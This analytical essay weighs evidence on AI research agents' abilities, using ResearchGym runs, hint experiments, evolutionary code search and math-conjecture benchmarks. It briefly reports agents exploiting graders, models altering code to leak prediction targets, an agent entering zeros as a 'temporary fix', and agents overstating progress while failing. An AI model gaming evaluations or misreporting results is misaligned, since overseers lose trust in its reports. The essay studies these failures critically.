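An idea that sounds new may also turn out badly. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either a model or another expert, without knowing beforehand how it would turn out. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. The table shows how the average ratings changed between the proposal and the finished project:

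| Rating | Model ideas | Expert ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every rating. Before the experiments, reviewers rated the model's ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the experts' ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' ideas 4.78, although that difference was not statistically significant. People carried out both sets of ideas, so an agent's poor programming can't explain the drop.

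The ResearchGym success has already partly passed this test, since its method ran and got a high score, so it is better evidence than a promising proposal. But reviewers rated the model's ideas as less novel once they had seen them worked out in full, and the agent's "directional margin" method also looks less novel once we examine its parts.

The largest comparison, reported by Times Higher Education, involves complete papers. Over 12 weeks, 936 AI agents working in laboratories run by people produced 936 studies. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on rigour, clarity and the detail needed to reproduce them, but lower on novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with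 89% of the human papers.

This gap is large, but its exact size depends on who rated novelty and how. At least some of the ratings came from a language model that read only the text, and Times Higher Education does not explain how the researchers decided which papers introduced something new. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites evidence that models reviewing papers focus on technical validity and neglect novelty compared with expert reviewers. A lenient rater might count the winning ResearchGym method as new for its combination of techniques, though a strict one might say it contains no new concept.

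The human researchers may also have dropped more of their weak ideas than the agents did. The agents produced as many studies as there were agents, so few of their projects can have ended without a paper. Human researchers abandon many projects and post the ones they think are worth reading, which raises the share of human papers that contain something new. A fairer comparison would include the abandoned projects or let the agents discard their weaker studies.

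It would also use judges who know the subject well enough to recognise an old idea under a new name. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had researchers review agents' papers on questions the researchers had studied themselves. The natural judges for the ResearchGym method would be specialists in contrastive attribution, who could say whether anything in it was new to them.

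## Working out what the failures show

Fourteen of the fifteen ResearchGym runs did not beat the baseline, but a failure counts against the agent's research ability only if a lack of that ability caused it. If a run fails because of a wrong setting in a command, we learn that the agent is careless with commands, but almost nothing about whether its idea was good.

### Engineering, management and judgment

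Garikaparthi and colleagues studied the records of more than 35 runs, including runs by Claude Code and Codex, and listed seven recurring problems. Apart from cheating, most of the failures were in engineering, management or judgment.

Engineering failures include crashes, wrong options and unfinished grading. In one run on cross-modal retrieval, the agent spent 221 minutes on setup, almost a third of its time. When it tested its person-search system, it used the option for finding text from an image instead of an image from text. None of its person-search results counted, and a better idea would not have helped. In another case, an agent finished all five folds on PAM, the main time-series dataset, but the grader rejected the results as incomplete because they were saved in a folder layout it did not expect.

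Management failures concern time, parallel jobs and memory. In one continual-learning run, Claude Code started training a model and did not realize that the training had crashed. The log file stopped growing at 12:57, nearly eight hours before the first of six checks that Claude Code made between 20:46 and 22:13. Each time, it found the same timestamp and file size. It noted that the timestamp was stuck, but decided that the output was probably waiting in a buffer and that rising memory use was a sign of progress. Long runs also overloaded the agents' own memory. The summaries that replaced old messages lost important details, and agents sometimes lost track of what they had already tried.

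Judgment failures are mistakes about what to believe and what to try next. In one run on replay buffers, the agent declared that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. The agent had not first reproduced the baseline or run a simple sanity check, so it could not tell a weak method from a broken program. In continual learning, where the baselines scored above 80%, agents with accuracies of 20% to 40% adjusted their settings instead of questioning the approach. Kirgis and colleagues also saw lapses of judgment in six-day projects.

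A single failure can involve all three. The frozen log began with a crash, which was an engineering failure, but the agent lost most of the day because it explained away the evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends finding the first failure in such a chain and asking whether the later ones would have happened without it. By that test the crash was the cause, but crashes are routine in research, and a competent person would have restarted the training within minutes. The lost hours are therefore better evidence about the agent's judgment than about its engineering.

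Simple errors also can't explain why the agent did so much better on some tasks than on others. About 85% of its actions ran without an error, with a range of 83% to 87% across tasks. Slow setup doesn't explain the difference either. The agent took an average of 252 minutes to make its first attempt at time-series explanation, where it had its only win, and 14 minutes on replay buffers, where it did worst.

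### Changing the conditions

We can find out which failures mattered most by removing one obstacle and seeing whether the scores improve. Garikaparthi and colleagues tried four changes: a larger budget, a hint, a tool for parallel jobs, and other companies' agents. The table gives normalized performance for all but the larger budget. Every figure outside the first column comes from a single run.

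| Task | GPT-5, mean of 3 ordinary runs | GPT-5 with a hint | GPT-5 with parallel jobs | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.403 | 0.885 | 0.660 | 0.979 | 0.985 |
| Materials tokenization | 0.165 | 0.829 | none | 0.490 | none |
| Cross-modal retrieval | 0.626 | 0.928 | none | 0.966 | none |
| Time-series explanation | 0.635 | none | none | 0.171 | none |
| Replay buffers | 0.141 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.497 | 0.217 |
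| Average, with "none" as 0 | 0.394 | 0.533 | 0.132 | 0.621 | 0.240 |

Another 12 hours and $10 for the best run on each task did not improve the results, and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries. This is good evidence that those runs had stalled, but not that the failed runs had enough time. The best runs had the least room to improve, and each continued from its existing code and notes. A fresh run with 24 hours from the start might plan differently. The paper gives no scores for the extended runs, so we can't see how close any of them came.

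In early runs, the researchers noticed that agents could not keep track of several experiments at once. The parallel-jobs experiment was meant to fix this, but it mostly produced new failures. On replay buffers, the agent started three training jobs, saw empty logs, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The jobs had been writing to a different folder from the one the grader read. The agent never found the mismatch and entered zeros as a "temporary fix", so the 0 in the table does not measure any method. On materials tokenization, the agent finished only a secondary sub-task that was easier to run.

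Three of the five parallel runs had no valid main score, compared with three of the fifteen ordinary runs. If the true failure rate were 20% in both cases, we would see three or more failures in five runs about 6% of the time. So the tool may have done harm, but the evidence is weak. The run on time-series explanation failed before any parallel job could start, because the program could not find its data, so that failure is not evidence about parallel work.

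The comparison with Codex and Claude Code changed the model, scaffold, time limit and budget together, so it can't show which change made the difference. Codex had a higher average score than the GPT-5 agent and completed 63% of the sub-tasks, compared with the GPT-5 agent's 26.5%. Claude Code's average of 0.240 is low mainly because some results are missing, including one the researchers voided. Its two valid scores average 0.60. With one run per task, neither average reliably predicts how the agent would do on another run.

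### What the hint changed

The hint experiment is the most informative of the four because it was designed to separate having an idea from carrying it out. The agent received a short description of the experts' core idea, without code or settings. Garikaparthi and colleagues reasoned that if the hint improved results a lot, the agent's main problem was choosing ideas, and if results stayed similar, the main problem was execution. No hinted run beat a baseline, and they concluded that execution was the stronger bottleneck.

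By their own rule, the results could suggest the opposite, since the average rose from 0.394 to 0.533. But the hinted and ordinary scores often measure different things:

- In continual learning, the hinted run finished "5 of 10 tasks". The main test has ten groups of classes, so its accuracy of 78.5% may cover only half of them, which would make the test easier.
- In materials tokenization, the hinted run scored higher mainly because it finished both datasets, which no ordinary run did. On each dataset taken alone, an ordinary run did better without the hint, with 83.3 against 67.5 on one and 82.3 against 75.7 on the other.
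- In cross-modal retrieval, the hinted run never reached the person-search tests. Its 0.928 matches its score for finding captions of everyday photographs, divided by the experts' score (80.6 ÷ 86.8).
- In time-series explanation, the grader rejected the hinted run's results because of the folder layout. Its saved scores give a normalized performance of about 0.77, which would raise the hinted average to 0.69.
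- In replay buffers, the experts' idea was to train a generator that invents useful experiences. The agent wrote one, but it never produced any, so the score of 0.021 came from the standard learning program without the idea.

The agents did not always test the idea in the hint, either. For materials tokenization, the experts trained a detector on 80,000 material concepts and used it to change how the tokenizer builds its vocabulary. The agent just added chemical terms to an existing vocabulary.

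The hinted runs were also short on four of the five tasks, using up their $10 in about three to five hours, whereas the winning run got its best score after more than nine. The hinted run on replay buffers also had the tool for background jobs, and sent more than 55 messages to check on a stalled job. If the other hinted runs had this tool, checking on jobs may have helped exhaust their budgets, and the experiment changed the tools as well as the idea.

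Even a perfectly controlled version could not support the conclusion with so few runs. Suppose that an agent needs both a good idea, with probability p, and a sound implementation, with probability q:

P(success) = p × q

A hint raises p to 1 and leaves q unchanged. If p and q are both 0.1, the success rate is 1% without a hint and 10% with one. Good ideas would then make success ten times as likely, yet five hinted runs would all fail more than half the time:

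(1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.59

The agent's failures with hints therefore show that execution is a bottleneck, but not that it is a bigger one than ideas. The calculation also assumes that the experts' idea is as easy to implement as the agent's own. That was probably false for replay buffers, where the agent's own methods only had to choose among existing experiences, while following the hint meant building a generator.

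### What one repaired bug can do

The three ordinary runs on continual learning used almost the same ideas, so their scores show how much execution can matter. For the first five hours, none of them got above 0.12 of the baseline's accuracy. Then one agent fixed a numerical fault in how its code merged the LoRA add-on into the model, and its score rose to 0.93. The other two runs peaked at 0.04 and 0.21.

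Imagine three agents with identical ideas, all stuck at 0.12 because of the same bug. One of them repairs it and reaches 0.93. Their scores have a mean of

(0.93 + 0.12 + 0.12) ÷ 3 = 0.39

and a standard deviation of 0.47. The paper reports a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.48 for the real runs, so a single repair in one run is enough to produce the whole spread. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that one agent had a far better idea than the others.

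We don't know that the other two runs had the same fault, since their code differed in its details. The researchers could easily check by applying the fix to both and running them again. If the scores rose to about 0.9, we could learn very little about the agents' ideas from the failures.

The winning run's late jump on time-series explanation may also have come from a code fix. If so, that run succeeded partly because it made the fix in time, and some of the failed runs may have had equally good methods whose code never worked properly.

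Debugging your own experiments is part of research, and a scientist who could never get an experiment to work would not discover much, however good her ideas. But debugging is also what AI agents already do best and what software can most easily support. Failing to debug an experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting limit than failing to recognise a bad hypothesis.

### Was it ideas or execution?

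The paper gives conflicting answers about whether ideas or execution held the agents back more. In the main text, it uses the hint results to argue that execution did. In the appendix, it calls ideation "the primary bottleneck" in continual learning and says that the agents had few debugging problems there. But in the same appendix, it credits the best run's success to fixing its implementation and reports that technical problems took up most of the hinted run's time.

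The two answers make more sense if they refer to different parts of the gap between the agent and the experts. The experts' idea improved on the baseline by 1.3 percentage points, from 86.75% to 88.01%, while the numerical fix improved the agent's accuracy by about 70 points. Whether the agent got anywhere near the baseline depended on execution. Missing the experts' idea can't explain an accuracy of 10% or 20%, because the baseline scores above 86% without it.

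Ideas may have mattered more once the code worked. The best run then levelled off at about 80%, still below the baseline, and the agent made small changes instead of looking for a different approach. Its idea may have reached its limit, or the code may have had more faults that the agent never found. The hinted run had the better idea but stopped at a similar accuracy and had technical problems of its own, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

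The cause of failure also varies between tasks. In the replay buffers task, the agent given the hint understood the idea but couldn't make it work, which suggests a problem with execution. In the materials tokenization task, the experts' solution required collecting thousands of documents and building a new dataset. Every agent without the hint wrote pattern-matching rules instead, which is much quicker. These agents may have lacked imagination, or they may have made a sensible choice with only twelve hours to work. We can't tell which from the records alone.

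### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

The large differences between runs of the same task could mean that the agents fail in a disorganised way, without any consistent fault. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure this. They divide a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes from one try to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. With squared errors, for example, it is

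Incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

The incoherence score runs from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose errors are purely random. Across the tasks and models tested, failures were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says the work was done in summer 2025 and covered frontier models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini.

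Garikaparthi and colleagues cite this work as a parallel to their own results, but high variance between runs doesn't make most of the error random. We can apply the formula to the three continual-learning runs, using the baseline's score of 1 as the target. They fell short by 0.07, 0.96 and 0.79, which is 0.61 on average:

Incoherence = 0.15 ÷ (0.61² + 0.15) ≈ 0.29

About 70% of the squared error comes from the runs' average shortfall, even though one run did more than four times as well as either of the others. This is only a rough estimate from three runs, but it shows how results can vary widely and still reflect a consistent weakness.

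The measure describes the pattern of errors, not their cause, so that consistent shortfall could come from a shared bug as easily as from a shared bad idea. A LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, similarly argues that incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* adds that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is easily confused with the everyday one. An agent that waits eight hours for a dead program looks incoherent in the everyday sense, but if it did so every time, its incoherence score would be 0.

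The link with task length is also uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that the main experiment grouped questions by how much reasoning the models used, and argues that the results don't establish the paper's conclusion. Questions that take more reasoning may simply be harder. To find out whether length itself makes research agents erratic, researchers would have to vary a project's length while keeping its difficulty the same.

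### Hidden ability or lack of control

The mundane failures are the best evidence that ResearchGym underestimates its agents. A doctoral student could get a folder name wrong and still be good at research. Software could check the options before a test starts, save results where the grader expects them, and send an alert when a log stops growing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that many failures that seem to be the model's come from other parts of the system. On this view, the ability behind the winning run was present in some of the failed runs too, and better tools would let agents use it.

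Codex gives this argument some support. The researchers found it strong at debugging and engineering, and it completed far more of the work, but it did not beat any baseline. Its scores on continual learning and cross-modal retrieval, 0.979 and 0.966, were each about 0.01 below the baseline's. Claude Code's 0.985 on continual learning also fell just short. When engineering problems no longer limited these agents, they roughly matched existing methods but did not beat them. However, the experts' lead over the baseline was small on both tasks, so an agent could fall just short of the baseline there without being a poor researcher.

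The failures of judgment are harder to blame on the tools. Claude Code had the information it needed about the frozen log but drew the wrong conclusion. Agents kept predicting success while their scores stayed near zero, and prompting did not stop them from waiting on dead jobs. They still managed experiments badly when the researchers gave them a tool for it. If an agent can't tell when its approach is failing, its success depends on whether its first idea happens to be good and its code happens to work. Mele would call this a simple ability, since the agent lacks the control that an intentional ability requires.

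However, Garikaparthi and colleagues describe the agent as unusually disciplined in the winning run, saying it tracked its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors. That discipline would be evidence of control if it led to the win. But people can easily see discipline in a run once they know it succeeded, and this run's scores fell for hours before the final jump. In a fairer test, reviewers who hadn't seen the final scores would rate how well each agent managed its experiments. Researchers could then check whether the better-managed runs scored higher.

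The judgment failures seem to me the more serious evidence against a dependable research ability, because deciding what a result means is central to research, unlike finding the right folder. But they don't show that the agents lack the ability, since the agents may judge better when they aren't also struggling with broken code and an overloaded memory.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Engineers would repair crashes, wrong options and misplaced files during a run, but give no advice about what to try or what the results mean. If the agents have a hidden ability, they should start to beat baselines. If they lack judgment, their scores should rise and then stop near the baseline, as Codex's did. On continual learning, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.4, so detecting an average improvement of that size with 80% probability would take about 16 runs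 with the repairs and 16 without.

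## Running many attempts and keeping the best

The strongest argument for taking rare successes seriously is that an agent with poor judgment can still be useful if something else evaluates its work. In ResearchGym, a script scores every method, so a laboratory could run the agent many times and keep only the method that works. If runs are cheap enough, a low success rate may hardly matter.

### What one success costs

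Suppose that every run succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. We always need at least one run, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves us where we started. The expected number of runs, N, is therefore

N = 1 + (1 − p) × N

which gives N = 1/p. Someone also has to check the apparent successes, and some of those will be false. If c is the cost of a run, v is the cost of checking one apparent success, and f is the probability that a run ends in a false one, then

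Cost per real success = c/p + v × (1 + f/p)

The term c/p pays for the runs. The rest pays for checking, because each real success comes with an average of f/p false ones.

A ResearchGym run cost $4.31 on average in calls to the model. Twelve hours on a graphics processor would add $24 at about $2 an hour, so a full-length run costs about $28. The success rate is much less certain than the price:

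| Success rate | Runs per success | Cost per success, before checking |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (top of the 95% interval) | 3 | $90 |
| 6.7% (observed) | 15 | $425 |
| 0.17% (bottom of the interval) | 590 | $17,000 |

At the observed rate, 44 runs would give a 95% chance of at least one success:

1 − (14/15)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.95

The attempts would cost about $1,250 and take half a day on 44 processors. A laboratory that spends millions of dollars training a model might be glad to pay even $17,000 for a better method.

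The money should probably go to new runs, since the best runs did not improve when given more time. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that gains typically levelled off after about nine hours. Stopping every run at that point would have saved money but lost the only success, because the winning run reached its winning score at about nine hours and 20 minutes.

### Learning from earlier attempts

Separate runs waste information, because each one starts without knowing what the others tried. Evolutionary code search passes that information on. It works in a cycle:

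1. Propose: a language model reads the starting code and writes a batch of changes.
2. Run: software applies each change to a copy of the code and runs the experiment.
3. Score: a script measures each result.
4. Keep: the system stores the programs with their scores and selects some of them, usually for a mix of high scores and variety.
5. Vary: the model receives the selected programs, writes new versions or combinations of them, and the cycle repeats.

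In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues applied a version of this approach to two problems in training language models. The post-training problem was to improve GRPO, a standard algorithm for teaching a model through trial and error, so that a small model would solve more math problems after a fixed training time. The pre-training problem was to train another small model from scratch to a set level of prediction error as fast as possible.

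The first batch contained only new ideas. In the second batch, half the ideas were variations on earlier ones that had beaten the baseline. For the other half, the model was given a random sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different. Later batches contained more variations and fewer new ideas.

Si and colleagues also built software to keep good ideas from failing because they were badly implemented. For each idea, a model wrote ten versions of the code change, with up to two repairs each, and the system ran the first version that fitted into the existing code. On the pre-training problem, the code ran successfully for more than 90% of the ideas from two Claude models.

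| | Baseline | Best from the search | Best human entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time needed | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human post-training entry was the best student entry from a Stanford graduate course, and the search roughly matched it. The human pre-training entry led a public speed contest, and the search's method was still more than nine times slower.

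Each model's search tried 500 ideas on post-training and 800 on pre-training. Testing a pre-training idea took 25 minutes on eight processors, so testing all 800 would take about 2,700 processor-hours, compared with at most 180 for ResearchGym's 15 main runs.

Si and colleagues compared the search with asking GPT-5 for up to 240 independent ideas and keeping the best. The two performed similarly at first, but the search was clearly ahead from the second batch on, so its gains did not come only from extra attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better methods as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet found the 69.4% method in one of the first few batches.

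Much of the gain may have come from adjusting settings, which takes less invention than a new algorithm. Si and colleagues had a language model classify each idea as either a change of settings or an algorithmic idea. It classified the best post-training method as a change of settings, along with a pre-training idea from Opus that reduced the prediction error from 3.255 to 3.147. Opus's best algorithmic idea reduced it to 3.141. If the classifications are right, changing settings alone achieved about 95% of the improvement that the best algorithmic idea did, and an ordinary tuning program with no language model might have achieved much of the same gain.

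### Training a model to have better ideas

Si and colleagues also tried to raise the success rate itself. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas, and rewarded it according to how well each idea scored when the software ran it, with no reward for ideas that failed to run.

The average improved, rising on post-training from 25.3% accuracy to 34.3% with failed ideas counted as zero. But the best idea in each batch did not improve, because the model had learned to produce safe ideas. On pre-training, two simple changes, replacing one standard component with another and averaging saved copies of a model, accounted for 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 by the end of training.

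The reward led the model to reason less and propose ideas that would run, because its longer chains of reasoning tended to produce ideas that were harder to implement and so failed more often. This raised the average result, which is useful to someone who will use every idea. But the variety of ideas collapsed, and keeping the best of many attempts relies on that variety to produce an exceptional result.

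### Comparing the search with something simpler

The best-known evolutionary system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improved several mathematical bounds, including limits on how tightly shapes can be packed. A later study applied it, together with other tools, to 67 problems. We can't calculate AlphaEvolve's cost per success because its budget is unknown (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*).

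Gideoni and colleagues tested how much the complexity of such systems improves results. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The first simple method asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. The second worked in rounds and showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run, without favouring those with higher scores.

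Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Sampling in rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so more runs could change the ranking. AlphaEvolve also did much better on one problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found 593, while neither simple method got past 438.

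The problem statement and hints that people supplied often mattered more than the search method. AlphaEvolve and all three systems in the comparison had improved one bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of 26 circles in all three runs with an expert's advice in its instructions, but in only one of three without it.

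These comparisons can't show whether the language model is needed, since even the simple methods used one to write every program. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) includes comparisons with methods that used no language model to design codes that protect quantum computers from errors. One method picked designs at random. Another was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best designs by fixed rules.

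| Method | Total information the best codes could hold |
|---|---|
| Random search | 299 |
| Search guided by a language model | 704 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,037 |

The language model's search needed 213,000 evaluations, which is much better than chance. The genetic algorithm, a conventional method that uses less compute, needed only 14,000.

The measure leaves out how many errors a code can withstand, and the genetic algorithm received no feedback on that. On a figure of merit that includes it, codes from another version of the genetic algorithm scored at most 4.0, while the language model's search scored 12.0. So the language model may have added something that the simpler total misses. ResearchGym needs the same kind of comparison, such as with the script that tries familiar options at random, which would measure its fluke rate.

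### When we know how many attempts failed

We can't use the cost formula without knowing about the failures, which developers often leave out when they announce a discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in September 2026, supplies the denominator. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

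Five models each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third during this test, but the attempt cost $405 and the researchers did not count it.

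At $300 per attempt, two successes in 68 attempts cost about $10,000 each. The 95% interval for the success rate is 0.4% to 10%, so the expected cost per success could be from about $3,000 to more than $80,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, under varying budgets and settings. In total, it resolved five of the 68 conjectures at a cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. The extra attempts show why an average success rate can mislead:

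| Conjecture | Completed attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 | 6 |
| No. 126 | 4 | 4 |
| No. 1 | 4 | 2 |
| No. 548 | 3 | 1 |
| No. 571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 others together | 172 | 0 |

Of these 192 attempts, 14 (7%) succeeded. If every conjecture had that success rate, the chance of six successes in six attempts on No. 74 would be less than one in a million. Astra could solve a few conjectures almost every time, and repeated attempts helped with a few more. On the other 56, the results are consistent with an average success rate between zero and about 2%.

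If the rate on a problem is zero, no number of attempts will solve it. For a set of tasks with different success rates pᵢ, the share that we expect to solve after k runs on each is

Average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

As k grows, this approaches the share of tasks on which the agent has any chance of success. If ResearchGym's agent has a weak general skill and succeeds in one run in 15 on every task, 44 runs on each of the five tasks would solve about 95% of them on average. If its skill is narrow and it only ever succeeds on time-series explanation, the same 220 runs would solve one task in five. We don't know which kind of skill it has, so the $425 estimate may apply to machine-learning problems in general or to almost none of them.

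One model's near-zero success rate may not last. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics that month.

### The 722 manuscripts

That release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August, when it published a selection of ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but the company did not say how many failures there had been.

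In October, OpenAI did give the number of problems it posed, which was roughly 4,000, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The article also reports that an average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dividing the 372 groups of results by 4,000 gives 9%, which isn't a reliable success rate because a group can contain several solutions or only partial progress. The model may also have solved more problems than appear in the release, since OpenAI published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some of the published proofs may be wrong, since not all have a version in Lean.

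The number of problems also doesn't show how many attempts were made. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but the company released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. OpenAI could have run the same prompt once or fifty times to get a paper. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

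If the model really had one try at each problem, the release is evidence of much greater reliability than anything in ResearchGym. To know how much greater, we would need the full list of 4,000 problems, with the number of attempts and the outcome for each.

### False successes and the cost of checking

More attempts produce more real successes, but they also produce more false ones. The share of apparent successes that are real is

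p ÷ (p + f)

and running more attempts does not change it. If 1% of runs end in a real success and 3% in a false one, a thousand runs will produce about ten real successes and 30 false ones. Choosing the highest score can make things worse, because a fault in the scoring may allow scores that no honest method could reach.

All three search studies had this problem. While Si and colleagues were developing the pre-training task, models several times changed the code in ways that gave the network access to the words it was supposed to predict. The quantum-code search was guided by inflated scores, because they relied on a faulty estimate of how many errors the codes could withstand. Gideoni and colleagues used systems to design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions, and measured each design's accuracy only three times during the search. The winning designs did worse when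 retested ten times, and a simple majority vote among several answers beat them all.

Even a high score obtained honestly may be too narrow to be useful. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best methods also work on larger models or other datasets. The 69.4% is also the method's highest accuracy at any point in training, measured on the same questions that the search used to compare ideas, so some of it is probably luck. The students were competing on the same score, so theirs may be inflated too.

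Checking results can easily cost more than generating them. Suppose an expert spends a day on each apparent ResearchGym success, at $800 a day, and half of those successes turn out to be false. Checking then costs $1,600 for every real success, nearly four times the $425 for the runs, so cheaper runs would hardly reduce the total.

In mathematics, Lean removes nearly all the work of checking results, because it verifies each proof automatically and makes false successes very rare. Proofs in ordinary language take far more work to check. In the second round of First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, 30 expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. A proof that Lean accepts may still be hard for people to learn from. Bloom wrote informal explanations of Astra's five solutions, but he and Adamczewski regard them as placeholders until experts write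 proper papers.

Machine learning has no equivalent of Lean, so people still have to investigate each high score themselves.

### Whose ability it is

Suppose a laboratory runs the ResearchGym agent 44 times and gets a method that beats the baseline. The whole system has then done something that a single run usually can't. That system includes the model, the software that starts and scores the runs, and the people who wrote the problem and the scoring script. Anyone who makes a claim about what "agents" can do has to say which of these it covers.

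We can see how much each part contributed by changing one at a time. Si and colleagues tried different models with the same search, and Opus kept improving after the others stopped, which is evidence that the models differ. Gideoni and colleagues found that different searches often gave similar results on the same problem, so the elaborate search contributed little. A change to the problem statement, made by people, had a large effect.

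An idea generator's success rate also depends partly on the model that implements the ideas. On post-training, 84% of Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it.

The model still deserves credit for proposing a good method, because even a perfect scoring script can only select from the methods proposed, and random search often fails to propose a good one. But a system that finds good methods by trying hundreds needs much less judgment from the model than research normally needs from a person. Such a system could be very productive on problems where attempts can be scored quickly and reliably, but of little use where each experiment takes a month.

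## Repeating the test with other codebases and newer models

A search can get better results just by trying more ideas, so better results don't show whether the models themselves are improving. If the ability behind the ResearchGym success is real and growing, newer models should succeed more often on the same tasks, and agents should also beat published methods on tasks that other researchers chose.

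### The same five tasks

The most direct test would be to run 2026 models on ResearchGym. At the end of May 2026, Garikaparthi and colleagues' leaderboard still listed only the three agents from the original paper, all of which used 2025 models. *InnovatorBench* (2025) also has a platform called ResearchGym, but it is a different project.

A good score from a newer model would also need careful checking. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) audited the graders of all five tasks and found a way to exploit each one. In continual learning, one measure averages the accuracy over the classes seen so far, so it can't distinguish a classifier that has forgotten nothing from one that has learned nothing. According to the audit, a classifier that learns nothing scores about the same as InfLoRA, an established method whose accuracy of about 86% is close to the baseline's. Codex and Claude Code also scored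 just below the baseline on this task. Someone should check that their classifiers learned the new classes, although the scores alone don't show that the agents exploited the measure.

A newer model may also have learned the withheld methods in training, so a fair repeat would need tasks from newer papers. Even then, 15 runs could show only a large rise in the success rate. If a newer agent succeeded in five of 15 runs, compared with one for GPT-5, the difference could still be chance. Two equally capable agents would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 8% of the time. With six successes, this would fall to 4%.

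### Beating published methods elsewhere

Other researchers have since built much larger sets of similar tasks. *RSI-Forge* (2026) turned papers into 120 environments and gave four models three sessions in each. In 68 environments (57%), at least one model beat the reproduced baseline in at least one session.

That looks far better than one run in fifteen, but it counts the best of twelve sessions. If only one session succeeded in each of the 68 environments, the average success rate would be about 5%. If all twelve did, it would be 57%:

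68 ÷ (120 × 12) ≈ 0.05

68 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.57

ResearchGym's 6.7% lies within this range, so the headline count doesn't show that success has become more frequent. The comparison requires the number of successful sessions for each model.

*RSI-Forge* also found that some agents submitted a worse solution than one they had saved earlier, even when the earlier one passed the automated checks. A success rate based on final submissions would therefore underestimate how often agents find good methods, but it would be the right measure for a laboratory that relies on the agent to choose its best solution.

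*JANUS* (2026) reports that its research system beat every supplied human method on 43.3% of the tasks in MLS-Bench-Lite, a set of problems about improving machine-learning methods. By comparison, the best of three runs in ResearchGym beat the baseline on one task in five. However, JANUS repeatedly predicts which ideas will work, tests them and revises its approach, so its result is more like those from searches that keep the best of many attempts. Its developers also measured the result themselves. The result is good evidence that a well-designed search can often beat published methods, but it doesn't measure how often a single attempt by the underlying model would.

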